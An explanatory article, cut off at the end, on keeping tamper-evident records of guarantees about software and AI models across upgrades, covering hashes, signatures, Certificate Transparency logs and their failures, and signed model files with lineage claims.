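# Upgrading AI and software systems while keeping a verifiable record of past guarantees

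## What it takes to change a system and keep the record of its guarantees

After release, makers of software and AI systems patch security holes, retrain models and replace whole products. They also state, for example, that a program encrypts what it stores, that a model refuses certain requests, or that the company will test every new release. A guarantee here is a statement by a named party about how a particular version of a system behaves, or about how its maker will act. A version is one exact state of a system or document. After an upgrade, the guarantee still describes the old version, but the public uses the new one.

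An invented case shows the difficulty. In March, a company releases version 1 of an assistant for pharmacy websites. In the company's tests, the assistant refuses all 500 requests to recommend a dose of a prescription drug, and the company publishes a statement that its assistant refuses such requests. In September, the company replaces version 1 with version 2, which is faster and makes fewer mistakes on most questions. The following March, a patient who got a dose recommendation from the assistant asks the company what it had promised and whether the promise held.

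### Four questions about an old guarantee

Answering her means settling four separate questions. Is the old guarantee still on record? Does it belong to an exact version? Has anyone shown carry-over, meaning evidence that a guarantee made for version 1 also holds for version 2? And who would notice if someone altered the record? Answering one question does little to settle the others, and a small change to the story can change one answer without changing the rest.

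If the March statement is still on the company's website, it is on record. But it refers only to "our assistant", nobody repeated the tests in September, and the company could reword it without outsiders noticing.

Or suppose the company took the page down in September, and the only surviving record is a line in one pharmacy's contract that reads "refusal statement for build a41f". The line identifies the version the statement was about but doesn't include the statement's text. Nobody has tested version 2 or kept a second copy of the contract to compare.

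A company can also show that a guarantee carries over to a new version without keeping a reliable record of it. The testers might have sent the same 500 requests to version 2 the night before the September release and seen it refuse all 500. If the company then overwrote the March statement and left the results in a spreadsheet that any employee can edit, with columns headed "old" and "new", the patient would still have nothing she could rely on.

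Finally, the company might have filed a fingerprint of the March statement, a short code computed from its text, with an outside archive and then lost the text. Readers of the archive could detect an altered statement because its fingerprint would not match, but they could not recover the original. Even the original named no version, and they could learn nothing from it about version 2.

The question about versions often causes trouble in everyday use. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, an essay from the non-profit TAIRC, describes a hypothetical public agency that tests a language model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday and gets materially different answers. The provider may have updated the model, pointed the same model name at a newer one, revised a safety policy or changed which tools the model can use. The difference may also be due to chance or a flaw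 in the agency's test. Without a durable record of versions, the agency cannot tell these explanations apart, so it no longer knows what Friday's results are evidence of.

### Guarantees about code, behaviour and conduct

The evidence needed depends on what the company guaranteed. It might have guaranteed something about its code, such as that the assistant's program never sends a customer's question to an advertiser. An engineer can check this by reading the program or, if the program is small and the property precise, by proving it mathematically. A sound proof covers every possible input, but only for the code the engineer examined. After an edit, the guarantee is unverified until someone checks the edited code.

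The promise about doses is a guarantee about measured behaviour, and the testers could only sample that behaviour. Five hundred refusals out of 500 is good evidence, but a model that recommended a dose in 0.6 percent of such cases would still pass 500 randomly chosen requests about one time in twenty (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). On a site that receives 100,000 dose requests a year, 0.6 percent is 600 recommendations. To carry the guarantee over to version 2, the company has to test again with the same requests, settings and scoring rules, so it must have kept them. It has to do this even if version 2 is better overall. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* describes an update that raises performance on most tasks and changes refusals in one narrow category. The provider can fairly call it an improvement, but a university that studies refusals now has a different object to study.

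Suppose the company also promised to repeat the dose tests on every new version and to publish the results. This guarantee concerns the company's future conduct, so testing version 1 cannot verify it. On the day of the promise, one can verify only that the company made it. Whether the company kept it becomes clear in September, when it publishes the results or fails to. The record therefore needs the dated text of the promise and an account of what the company did afterwards, and the relevant version is that of the policy document, not the software. AI developers' safety policies contain many such promises, and developers revise these policies too. If a new policy drops a promise, testing cannot carry it over, and the record can only show when the promise was dropped.

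### Why makers cannot simply stop upgrading

The company could keep its March statement current by never changing version 1, but version 1 may have faults that nobody knew about in March. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard of June 2026 by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes how this tends to go. A maker releases a product with statements about its security. An analyst finds a weakness in one component, and a third party later shows that attackers could exploit it. The maker publishes a vulnerability report and advice to users, then an update that shields the weak component, then a patch for the component, and finally a release with a new version of it that both maker and customers consider secure. The maker may have issued the first statements in good faith. Freezing the product would have kept those statements attached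 to it but left the weakness in place. The TAIRC essay makes the same objection to freezing AI models, because the known weaknesses would stay reproducible along with the test results.

The guarantee can also be mistaken. If all 500 test requests were in English, and the assistant recommends doses to customers who write in Portuguese, then the March statement was false of version 1 from the start. The company needs a corrected model and a corrected statement, but it should not edit the March text, because the patient's question is about what the company told people at the time. According to Birkholz and colleagues, a maker following the standard who learns that a product's quality has changed should register a new signed statement about the same product, and the earlier statement stays in the sequence.

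### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) require that the function h be easy to compute and that it be infeasible to find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs x and x′ with h(x) = h(x′). They also mention a weaker requirement, that an attacker given one document cannot find a second with the same hash. For a fixed, public hash function, the weaker requirement would not be enough here, because the maker writes the guarantee. The maker could prepare a strict and a loose version with the same hash, publish the strict one, and produce the loose one later.

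Russ Cox's essay *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes a hash as a commitment to a sequence of bits. If the company publishes the hash of version 1's files in March, it cannot later pass off other files as version 1. The commitment holds only while it is impractical to find different files with the same hash. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but in 2017 researchers demonstrated a practical way to produce such collisions. SHA-256 is its common replacement.

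A hash identifies a version but doesn't describe it. Version 2's hash will differ from version 1's whether the company retrained the model or moved one comma in its instructions, and a pharmacist can't learn anything about doses from either hash.

A signer computes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page by NIST, the US standards institute, the signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, published in 2023, adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily disown it.

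That helps only a person who has kept a copy. Suppose the company signs its March statement, deletes it in September, then writes a softer one, dates it March and signs that. Both signatures are valid, because the check uses only the key and the text, not anything else the company has signed. A patient who finds the softer statement on the website and checks its signature will see nothing wrong. Haber and Stornetta acknowledge a similar problem with a service that adds a date to a document's hash and signs the result, since neither the hash nor the signature stops a dishonest service from certifying a false date. They draw a comparison with a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to remove or insert one without leaving a trace. Signed documents on a maker's own server lack this protection. Birkholz and colleagues want to make sure that makers cannot "hide or shred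 the evidence when it becomes inconvenient later", and signing alone does not achieve that.

### Attestation and remote attestation

An attestation is a signed statement that ties a claim to one exact version. For the pharmacy assistant, the company might sign a statement that the version whose files have hash a41f refused 500 of 500 dose requests on 3 March. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the word has a second official use, for signed measurements that a machine's hardware stores about the software on it. "Remote attestation" refers to this second use, in which a distant party can check the measurements.

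The company attested a file, but the pharmacy's customers talk to a server that may be running a different one, so the pharmacy needs evidence of what the server is running. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 document from the same internet standards body, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain how a machine can give evidence about itself. When the machine powers up, code in read-only memory, which an attacker cannot easily change, measures the bootloader, typically by hashing it, before letting it run. The bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel before starting it, and the kernel can do the same for an application. Each layer signs its measurement or stores it where the measured layer cannot tamper with it. A remote verifier compares the measurements with reference values (known-good measurements, often from the manufacturer) and sends its verdict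 to whoever decides whether to trust the machine.

The verifier still has to trust something, usually the manufacturer's claim that the hardware measures correctly. The comparison is also designed to fail after an upgrade, because version 2 produces new measurements. A verifier that accepts only version 1 will reject them until someone adds version 2 to the list. When the check passes again, the pharmacy knows that version 2 is on the list and that the server is running it, but testers still have to determine whether version 2 refuses dose requests.

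### A chain of three entries

Haber and Stornetta linked separate records in a hash chain, where each entry contains the hash of the entry before it: H(n) = h(text of entry n, H(n−1)). Suppose the company keeps such a chain, and that version 2 in fact did worse on the dose tests. The four-character hashes below are made up; real ones have 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
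|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March: version 1 (a41f) refused 500 of 500 dose requests | none | 3b90 |
| 2 | September: version 2 (7c02) replaced version 1 and refused 471 of 500 | 3b90 | d6e1 |
| 3 | January: version 2.1 (e95b) fixed a security fault; dose tests not repeated | d6e1 | 58fa |

Someone at the company now changes 471 to 500 in entry 2, which changes the entry's hash from d6e1 to, say, 90c4. Entry 3 still contains d6e1, so any reader who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Entry 1 is unaffected. To hide the edit, the forger has to write 90c4 into entry 3, which changes that entry's hash from 58fa to, say, 1d7b. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who recorded 58fa beforehand can tell that the final hash has changed.

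So a chain that never leaves the company's server protects very little, since the company can recompute all of it in an instant. Haber and Stornetta dealt with this by scattering the links among the customers of the time-stamping service. The nth customer's certificate is

C(n) = (n, t(n), id(n), y(n); L(n)), where L(n) = (t(n−1), id(n−1), y(n−1), H(L(n−1))).

Here t is the time, id the customer's number, y the hash of the document, and L the link, which repeats the previous customer's details and hashes the previous link. The service also tells each customer who came next. Anyone who doubts a certificate can call the next customer, whose certificate must contain the same y(n), and then the one after that. A dishonest service could still invent a whole chain of certificates, but the chain would have to be longer than the most suspicious challenger would be willing to check. The company Surety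 used the idea commercially from 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber with the chain's current hash in the *New York Times*. Because the hash was printed there, a forger would have to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper.

The same paper offers a second design, in which the document's hash seeds a pseudorandom generator that picks k customers as witnesses. Each of them must sign the document with the time. A forger who wants only dishonest witnesses has to keep altering the document until its hash selects them. If a fraction ε of the customers is dishonest, this takes about (1/ε)^k attempts, or about 10^15 when half are dishonest and k = 50.

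Later work made the outsiders' part a routine check. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assume an untrusted log operator who must prove to auditors that individual entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with what they saw before. Such logs arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree to keep the proofs short. A reader who remembers an earlier state of the log will detect any removal. Cox notes that an operator who can tell readers apart may still show them different histories, which is called a split view. The operator must then keep showing each deceived reader the false history forever, and two readers who were shown different histories can prove the deception by comparing signed summaries of the log.

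The record-keeping system needs upgrades as well. The supply-chain standard by Birkholz and colleagues allows the operator of a log to change the rules for admitting entries at any time, but the operator must record the rules in the log too, and auditors must be able to repeat the checks that applied when each entry was added. The research centre DIMACS describes a method that Haber and Stornetta published with Dave Bayer for replacing an ageing hash function by time-stamping the document and its old certificate together under the new function. If someone breaks the old function after that, the new certificate still provides evidence that the document existed at the time recorded in the old one.

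## How Certificate Transparency keeps a log that can only grow

Certificate Transparency applies linked hashes and outside checking to the certificates behind secure web connections. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it has to check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank. The certificate is a statement that it does, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers have approved to issue certificates. This claim is simpler than the pharmacy company's claim about refusals, but a false certificate can do harm for as long as it goes undetected.

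In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and obtained certificates for domains they did not own. Attackers used one for Google's domains to intercept the traffic of internet users in Iran. Browsers accepted the certificate because its signature was genuine, and Google had no public list to check for certificates issued in its name. Google engineers began work on such a list the same year.

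*RFC 6962* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes public append-only logs. An operator can add entries to such a log but cannot remove or alter them undetected. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) revised the design. Log operators did not adopt the revision, but both documents use the same tree of hashes, and RFC 9162 explains it more fully.

An authority usually submits a certificate to a log before issuing it. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period. *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (Andrew Ayer, 2018) gives this period as 24 hours for every log that Chrome then trusted. The authority embeds timestamps from several logs in the certificate, and browsers reject certificates without them. Without this requirement, Ayer points out, an authority could keep its bad certificates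 out of the logs. Chrome has enforced the requirement for all new certificates since April 2018, and Firefox on desktop computers has enforced it since February 2025.

### A tree of hashes

With a plain hash chain, a reader who wants to check one old entry has to work through all the entries after it. The logs use a Merkle tree instead, in which the operator combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Each entry d first gets a leaf hash:

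leaf hash = H(0x00 ‖ d)

H is the hash function (SHA-256 in the 2013 design), 0x00 is a single zero byte, and ‖ means that one string follows the other. Two neighbouring hashes x and y then give a node hash:

node hash = H(0x01 ‖ x ‖ y)

The different first bytes distinguish entries from nodes. Without them, a dishonest operator could present the string x ‖ y as a log entry, and its hash would match a node already in the tree.

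If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left side holds as many entries as the largest power of two below that number, and the right side holds the rest. Laurie and colleagues give the example of a log with seven entries, d0 to d6. Four go on the left and three on the right, and the three split again into two and one.

```
            root
         /        \
      k              l
    /   \          /   \
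  g       h       i     j
 / \     / \     / \    |
a   b   c   d   e   f   |
|   |   |   |   |   |   |
d0  d1  d2  d3  d4  d5  d6
```

The letters a to f and j are leaf hashes, and the other letters are node hashes, so g = H(0x01 ‖ a ‖ b). The hash at the top, the root, depends on every entry. From time to time the operator signs a checkpoint, called a signed tree head in the two documents, which states the date and time, the number of entries and the root. Laurie and colleagues forbid operators to sign new checkpoints more often than their declared rate, because an operator who signed a new one for every request could use it to mark and track individual readers.

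### Checking that an entry is in the log

Suppose a reader has the checkpoint for seven entries and wants to know whether d3 is among them. The operator sends an inclusion proof, the shortest list of hashes that the reader needs to get from d3 to the root. Here it is c, g, l. The reader computes:

1. d = H(0x00 ‖ d3)
2. h = H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d)
3. k = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h)
4. root = H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l)

If the result equals the signed root, d3 is in the log. An operator who had left d3 out would have to find values for c, g and l that produce the signed root, which is infeasible. The reader does not need the other six entries for this check.

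### Checking that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof leaves open what the log contained last month. Suppose the reader also stored the checkpoint from when the log had three entries. The root was then

old root = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ c)

because g covers d0 and d1, and c stood alone on the right. The reader now asks for a consistency proof, a list of hashes showing that the seven-entry log contains the three-entry log unchanged. The operator sends c, d, g, l.

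The reader first hashes g and c together and compares the result with the stored root. A match confirms that g and c are the hashes the operator committed to earlier. The reader then uses the same g and c to compute h = H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d), k = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h) and H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l), and compares the last value with the new root.

If the operator has changed d1 in the meantime, b and g change too. Each value of g matches only the root it was computed for, so the operator could pass both comparisons only by finding a collision in the hash function. A reader whose last checkpoint covered four entries needs only one hash, l, because the root of that smaller tree was k.

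For a log of n entries, a consistency proof contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. With a billion entries, that is 31 hashes, or 992 bytes at 32 bytes each. An inclusion proof for the same log contains at most 30 hashes. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to each limit.

The design closely follows a tree that Crosby and Wallach presented in 2009. They tested a prototype on a system log of 80 million events. To prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, a classic hash chain might require 800 MB of data, while the prototype returned a 3 KB proof. The prototype took in 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when the signing was done elsewhere. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built the same type of log for the actions of AI agents on a user's own computer. At 10,000 entries, each inclusion proof took 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, which matches the formula.

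### What the proofs leave open

Both proofs compare the log with a root, but the operator chooses which root each reader sees. Suppose d3 in the seven-entry log is a fraudulent certificate for a bank. The operator builds a second tree with a harmless certificate in its place, then shows the first tree to browsers and the second to the bank. The trees agree on the first three entries, so a reader who stored the three-entry checkpoint will get a valid consistency proof to either tree. This is called a split view, and neither the browser nor the bank can discover it alone.

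In 2013, Laurie, Langley and Kasper wrote that Merkle trees remove the need to trust logs blindly, since readers can compare roots. In the 2021 revision, Laurie and colleagues are more cautious, saying that a log's operator can get around the auditing by showing different readers inconsistent views, so one must treat each log as a trusted third party. Readers who do not know each other need a way to exchange roots before they can compare them, and the revision does not define one.

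An operator can also sign a timestamp and never add the certificate to the log, and browsers that check only the timestamp's signature will still accept the certificate. Anyone who holds the timestamp can ask for an inclusion proof once the promised period is over, and a failure to supply one is evidence that the operator broke its promise. But a browser that asked would reveal to the operator which website its user had visited, so Laurie and colleagues prefer that websites supply the proof themselves. Even with an honest operator, a false certificate can be in use for up to twice the promised period, or two days if that period is 24 hours, before anyone can find it in the log.

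Someone also has to read the log for it to protect anyone. Crosby and Wallach note that if an operator knows in advance that no one will audit a particular entry or checkpoint, the operator can safely tamper with it. It is enough for some auditor to check each checkpoint, but at least one auditor has to be honest. Zhang's log has the same limit on a smaller scale. Someone with full control of the computer could stop the logging program, alter the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Zhang leaves defenses against this attack to future work with trusted hardware and copies of the roots kept elsewhere.

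### Monitors and witnesses

A monitor is a service that downloads every entry in a log. It checks the signature on the latest checkpoint, rebuilds the tree from the entries and compares its root with the one in the checkpoint. It also looks for particular certificates, such as all those for a bank's domains, so that the bank can ask about any it did not order. *Transparency Logs*, a guide from the log software project transparency.dev, explains that a monitor cannot rely on an ordinary search service because the log's proofs do not show that search results are complete. The missing result may be the fraudulent certificate. To let readers verify search results, an operator would have to add another data structure, called a verifiable map.

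Who can check a log entry depends on what it contains. Only the bank knows whether it asked for a certificate. In the public log for Go programming language packages, each entry lists a package's name, version and hash, so anyone can check that no version has two different hashes. This is closer to what a record of software guarantees needs. A maker who replaced the code behind an existing version number would have to either leave the new code out of the log or add a conflicting entry that everyone can see.

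Witnesses are meant to prevent split views. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last checkpoint it signed for a log, asks for a consistency proof to the next one, and countersigns only if the proof is valid. It does not need to understand the entries. Suppose readers accept a checkpoint only if three out of five named witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both. To create a split view, the operator would therefore have to corrupt a witness, whereas without witnesses it would only have to keep two readers from comparing checkpoints.

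There is little evidence of how widely witnesses are used in 2026. transparency.dev offers witness software for any log that uses the common checkpoint format, but browsers accept certificates based on timestamps from approved logs, not witness signatures. A March 2026 draft of the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) includes a similar service, the "cosigner", which signs views of a log to vouch for its correct operation. For web certificates, then, readers still depend mostly on monitors and on the use of several logs at once.

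### How logs have failed

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor, Cert Spotter, raised an alert about Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. The root it had computed from the first 65,569,149 entries did not match the one DigiCert had signed. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), Ayer describes how he reported the mismatch to a public mailing list and traced it to entry 65,562,066. Google's team replied on the list that it had also seen problems. DigiCert found that the entry had "shifted one bit" before the signing. Ayer flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn and found the damaged version that was in the tree. The two hashes in his message to the list show that the first byte was b6 instead of b7.

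DigiCert could not repair the damage. It would have needed either to find a certificate that hashed to the damaged value, which is infeasible, or to sign a second root for the same number of entries, which monitors treat as proof of tampering. In an earlier failure, the operator of the Nimbus 2018 log only had to correct the entries it was sending out, because the tree itself was sound. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, set the retirement for 21 July and wrote that there was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault, since a hardware error or a cosmic ray can flip a bit. Existing certificates continued to work. Chrome still counted the log's earlier timestamps if the certificate had at least one other timestamp from a log that was not retired.

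A year earlier, DigiCert (2020) determined that vulnerabilities in Salt, a server-management program, might have exposed the signing key of another of its logs, CT2. DigiCert made the log read-only on 3 May 2020, and it was retired on 19 May. Anyone who stole the key could have signed timestamps for certificates that were never in the log. DigiCert did not believe that anyone had misused the key, but it advised certificate authorities to replace timestamps from after the afternoon of 2 May. Browser makers still counted the log's old timestamps towards the minimum number that a certificate needs. Ayer defends this decision by arguing that the minimum only forces authorities to use several logs, and that a separate rule still requires a timestamp from a log in good standing.

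Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 ended the life of the log.

| Type of failure | Number | Fatal to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Operator signed a timestamp but never added the entry | 6 | 6 |
| Operator added entries later than promised | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Signed checkpoint inconsistent with the log | 4 | 4 |
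| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Entry inconsistent with the log | 1 | 1 |
| Compromised signing key | 1 | 1 |

Some of the inconsistent checkpoints came from simple mistakes. In 2016, an operator used a real log's key for a test log, and in 2020 another connected a test log to the live database, which ruined two logs. To an outside observer, these accidents can look the same as a deliberate split view. Ayer's list of causes includes no deliberate deception, though he marks four as unknown. The absence of deception from his list is only weak evidence that operators are honest, because a carefully maintained split view is the failure a lone monitor is least likely to notice.

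Ayer mainly advises operators to add an entry, then sign and store the new checkpoint, before they issue a timestamp. He estimates that this, together with simpler storage and safeguards against configuration mistakes, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

### Replacing logs and changing their format

Operators upgrade a log mainly by starting a new one. Laurie and colleagues require an operator to fix the log's key, hash function and signature algorithm before it opens, and to keep them for the log's life. If an algorithm becomes unsafe, the operator freezes the log and starts another, which takes any unexpired certificates that need fresh timestamps. Changing the key also requires a new log, and in the 2013 design the hash of the public key identifies the log.

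Many logs also have a planned end. Operators divide them by certificate expiry date, so a log with "2025h2" in its name is for certificates that expire in the second half of 2025.

In the older format, a server answers each request for a proof. In 2023, the engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed the Static CT API, in which the operator publishes the tree as files called tiles, and readers assemble the proofs themselves. Authorities still submit certificates the same way. According to Let's Encrypt (2025), a non-profit authority that also runs logs, the new logs are much cheaper to operate and more often available. The format also removes the delay between issuing a timestamp and adding the entry, during which operators could forget certificates they had accepted.

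Let's Encrypt announced in August 2025 that it would end its older-format logs. In January 2026, it gave notice that it would shut down the 2025 portions of Oak, its older-format log (McPherrin, 2026, *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*). The 2025 portions of its two newer-format logs, Sycamore and Willow, would become read-only and stay online until at least the end of February.

Both formats had failures during the changeover. DigiCert's Yeti 2025 log had unrecoverable errors, and *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced its retirement in July. Then a bug in newer log software put incorrect data into two entries of IPng's halloumi2026h2 log. IPng retired that log on 8 September 2025 and opened a replacement. In October, *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy* (DeBlasio, 2025) clarified how Chrome's team expects operators to detect and respond to such incidents.

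A larger change is still in draft. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the logging into the certificate itself. This is meant to reduce the overhead of logging as certificates become shorter-lived and authorities adopt the much larger signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. An optional smaller form of the certificate contains no signatures but works only for browsers with up-to-date information about the log.

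### What happens to old entries

According to Laurie and colleagues, an operator closing a log should announce the closure, stop accepting certificates, finish adding everything it promised to add, and publish a final checkpoint. It can then destroy the signing key. It should keep the log online until every certificate in it has expired or appears in another log, but they don't require it to preserve entries after that. This is reasonable for certificates, because browsers reject them after they expire. A log of statements about products would need to keep entries longer, because the pharmacy patient asks about a statement a year after the company made it, when the product has changed.

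Some operators do keep an archive. In *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (19 January 2026), Valsorda reported that this log was offline and offered its contents as a torrent, a download that volunteers can help host. He also published instructions for other operators whose logs are too large for the Internet Archive. Anyone who has the final checkpoint can rebuild the tree from such a copy and confirm that it is complete. Ayer replied within half an hour that Chrome still listed the log as usable and did not check whether a certificate's expiry date fell within the log's range. Until Chrome changed the listing, it could accept timestamps from a log that nobody could query.

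A sudden failure leaves no time to archive a log. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, DeBlasio (2022) announced that Chrome was retiring two logs after database failures that DigiCert could not repair. In the mailing-list thread *Yeti CT log database issue* (2022), a participant wrote that the copy of one log held by crt.sh, a public certificate search site, was considerably behind and that Google's copy seemed to be somewhat behind too. Any entry that neither had fetched was at risk, because nobody can recover a certificate from its hash.

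## How signed model files tie claims to a version

Publishers of open AI models upload them to model hubs, websites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle where anyone can download the files. They usually add a model card, a page describing the model's purpose, test results and risks. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) points out that users have to trust the card without being able to verify it. Users also can't be sure that the files are the ones the publisher uploaded. Researchers once found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which attackers could have used to upload models under other people's names.

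Sigstore, an open-source project, applies the approach of Certificate Transparency to software signing. It began after the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, and its model-signing library extends this approach to AI models.

### Signing a model and checking the signature

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights (the numbers learned in training), configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights of one version with the configuration of another, and every signature would still be valid. The library therefore signs a list of all the files:

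1. The publisher's computer hashes every file. It can split a large file into chunks C1 to Cn, of 1 GB by default, and compute H(H(C1) ‖ … ‖ H(Cn)).
2. It writes the path and hash of each file into a list called a manifest.
3. The publisher logs in with an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. The computer generates a new pair of keys, and Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues a certificate that ties the public key to the publisher's identity. The certificate is typically valid for 10 minutes.
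4. The computer signs the manifest with the secret key, which it then no longer needs.
5. It sends the signature, the certificate and a hash of what it signed to Rekor, Sigstore's public append-only log. Rekor returns an inclusion proof.
6. The publisher posts the manifest, signature, certificate and proof beside the model in one small file.

A user who downloads the model tells the software whose signature to expect. The software checks the signature, certificate and log proof, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives an example with Granite, an IBM language model. The user signs the model, verifies it, deletes the file config.json and verifies it again. The second check fails, although the weights are unchanged.

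Hashing takes nearly all the time needed to sign a large model. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 14 GB of Gemma 2B in 1.4 seconds, while the 2,276 GB of Llama 3.1 405B took 32 minutes. Hashing slows sharply once the files no longer fit in memory. Signing and logging added about half a second per model. Verifying the signature took about 6 milliseconds, but the user also has to hash the files again.

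A publisher can search the log for signatures it did not make, much as a bank looks for certificates it did not order. An attacker with a leaked hub token can replace the files on the hub but cannot sign the new ones as the publisher without also getting into the publisher's identity account. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could act as identity providers themselves. This would make signing easier, but a single break-in might then let an attacker both replace the files and sign them.

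A signature doesn't protect a user who checks it against the wrong name. Attackers on Hugging Face have imitated well-known organisations, and an imitator can sign its own models. Rekor also stores only hashes, so model files that the publisher deletes can't be recovered from it.

### Which claims a user can check

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, origin and properties. Each claim ends with "as attested by identity A". A valid signature confirms who made the claim, but the user's ability to check the claim itself varies.

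| Claim | Example | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The files of version 1 have hash a41f | Whether the downloaded files match |
| Origin | The company trained a41f on these data with this program | Usually only who signed the claim |
| Property | a41f refused 500 of 500 dose requests | The result, if the user has the files, the requests and the scoring rules |

According to CoSAI, users should first decide whether they trust the signer, and trust that signer less if a claim turns out to be false. This only works if someone discovers that the claim is false. Another team may discover a false test result for an open model by repeating the test, but a false statement about training data could go unnoticed for years.

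Meiklejohn and colleagues designed a way for trainers to commit to their data without publishing it. The trainer places a masked hash of each item in a Merkle tree, at a position computed with a secret key, and publishes the root. To show a novelist that her book is not among the items, the trainer proves that the book's position is empty. The positions look random and each hash includes a random value, so the proof reveals nothing about the other items. Committing to 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. However, the proof covers only the exact text checked, and a copy of the book with an extra space would have a different position. Meiklejohn and colleagues also acknowledge that the trainer could commit to one set of data and train on another.

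To rule that out, someone has to check the training itself. A trainer could give an auditor the data and a full transcript of the training, but many companies want to keep their data private. A zero-knowledge proof would let the trainer show that it ran the training correctly without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) develops such proofs but notes that proving training still takes a lot of computation for large language models.

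*ReplayAudit* (2026) proposes partial checks for companies that pay someone else to train a model further. The trainer seals a record of the model's error and the size of the change at each step. An auditor then uses the record to choose which stretches of training to rerun. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, choosing stretches this way reduced the median audit time by 49 and 67 percent for audits designed to catch wrong learning rates, but increased it by 38 percent for skipped updates that did not stand out in the record.

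### A base model, fine-tuned and then quantised

Suppose version 1 of the pharmacy assistant started as an open base model from a research lab. The company fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a smaller set of the company's own data. It then quantised the result, storing the weights at lower precision so that the model would run on cheaper hardware. The base, fine-tuned and quantised models each have their own set of files, and each set has its own hash.

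| Files | Hash | Signed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52d0 | Lab: trained on corpus K; refused 96% of requests in a test on dangerous chemicals |
| Fine-tuned model | a41f | Company: made from 52d0 with 20,000 pharmacy conversations; refused 500 of 500 dose requests |
| Quantised model | c6b8 | Company: made from a41f with tool T, at 4 bits per weight |

The lab's signature is still valid for 52d0, and the company's dose-test statement is still valid for a41f, but neither applies to c6b8. CoSAI asks producers to sign the new files after every such step. A new signature restores the integrity claim, but the company has to rerun the dose tests before it can sign a refusal claim for c6b8. If it serves customers from the quantised files without rerunning them, its March statement covers a model that no customer uses. Quantising may change only a few answers in a thousand, but a few dose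 recommendations among them would break the company's promise that the model refuses to give them.

Some claims about origin carry over to later versions. If the lab trained 52d0 on corpus K, that corpus also helped to shape a41f and c6b8. A claim that the lab left a certain textbook out of the data does not automatically carry over, because the company's conversations may quote the textbook. The company would have to make its own claim about the data it added. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose dividing the work this way for image models. Whoever fine-tunes the model proves that they added no copyrighted images, and others examine the base model.

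In the table, "made from" followed by a hash is a lineage link. Without these links, c6b8 and a41f would look unrelated. A reader who has only the quantised files can follow them to find the dose test on a41f and the lab's test on 52d0, and treat both as evidence about earlier versions. The links point only to earlier versions, so a lab that discovers a fault in 52d0 has no list of the models made from it.

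The link is itself a claim by the company. Anyone who has a41f and the quantising tool can test it by repeating the conversion, if the tool always produces the same output. The fine-tuning is harder to repeat because the conversations are private. CoSAI describes lineage links as a more advanced stage than basic signing. When it published its paper, support for signed claims about origin was still planned for future releases of the model-signing library.

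### Recording a model's whole life

A company may update a model thousands of times between two releases. *AuditableLLM* (2025) describes a hash chain with a record for each update. Its experiments use LoRA, a method that leaves the base model fixed and trains a small add-on. For update t, the software hashes the change in the add-on's weights, Δθ(t), and combines the result with metadata m(t), such as the type of update and the reason for it:

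h(t) = H(h(t−1) ‖ H(m(t) ‖ H(Δθ(t)) ‖ time))

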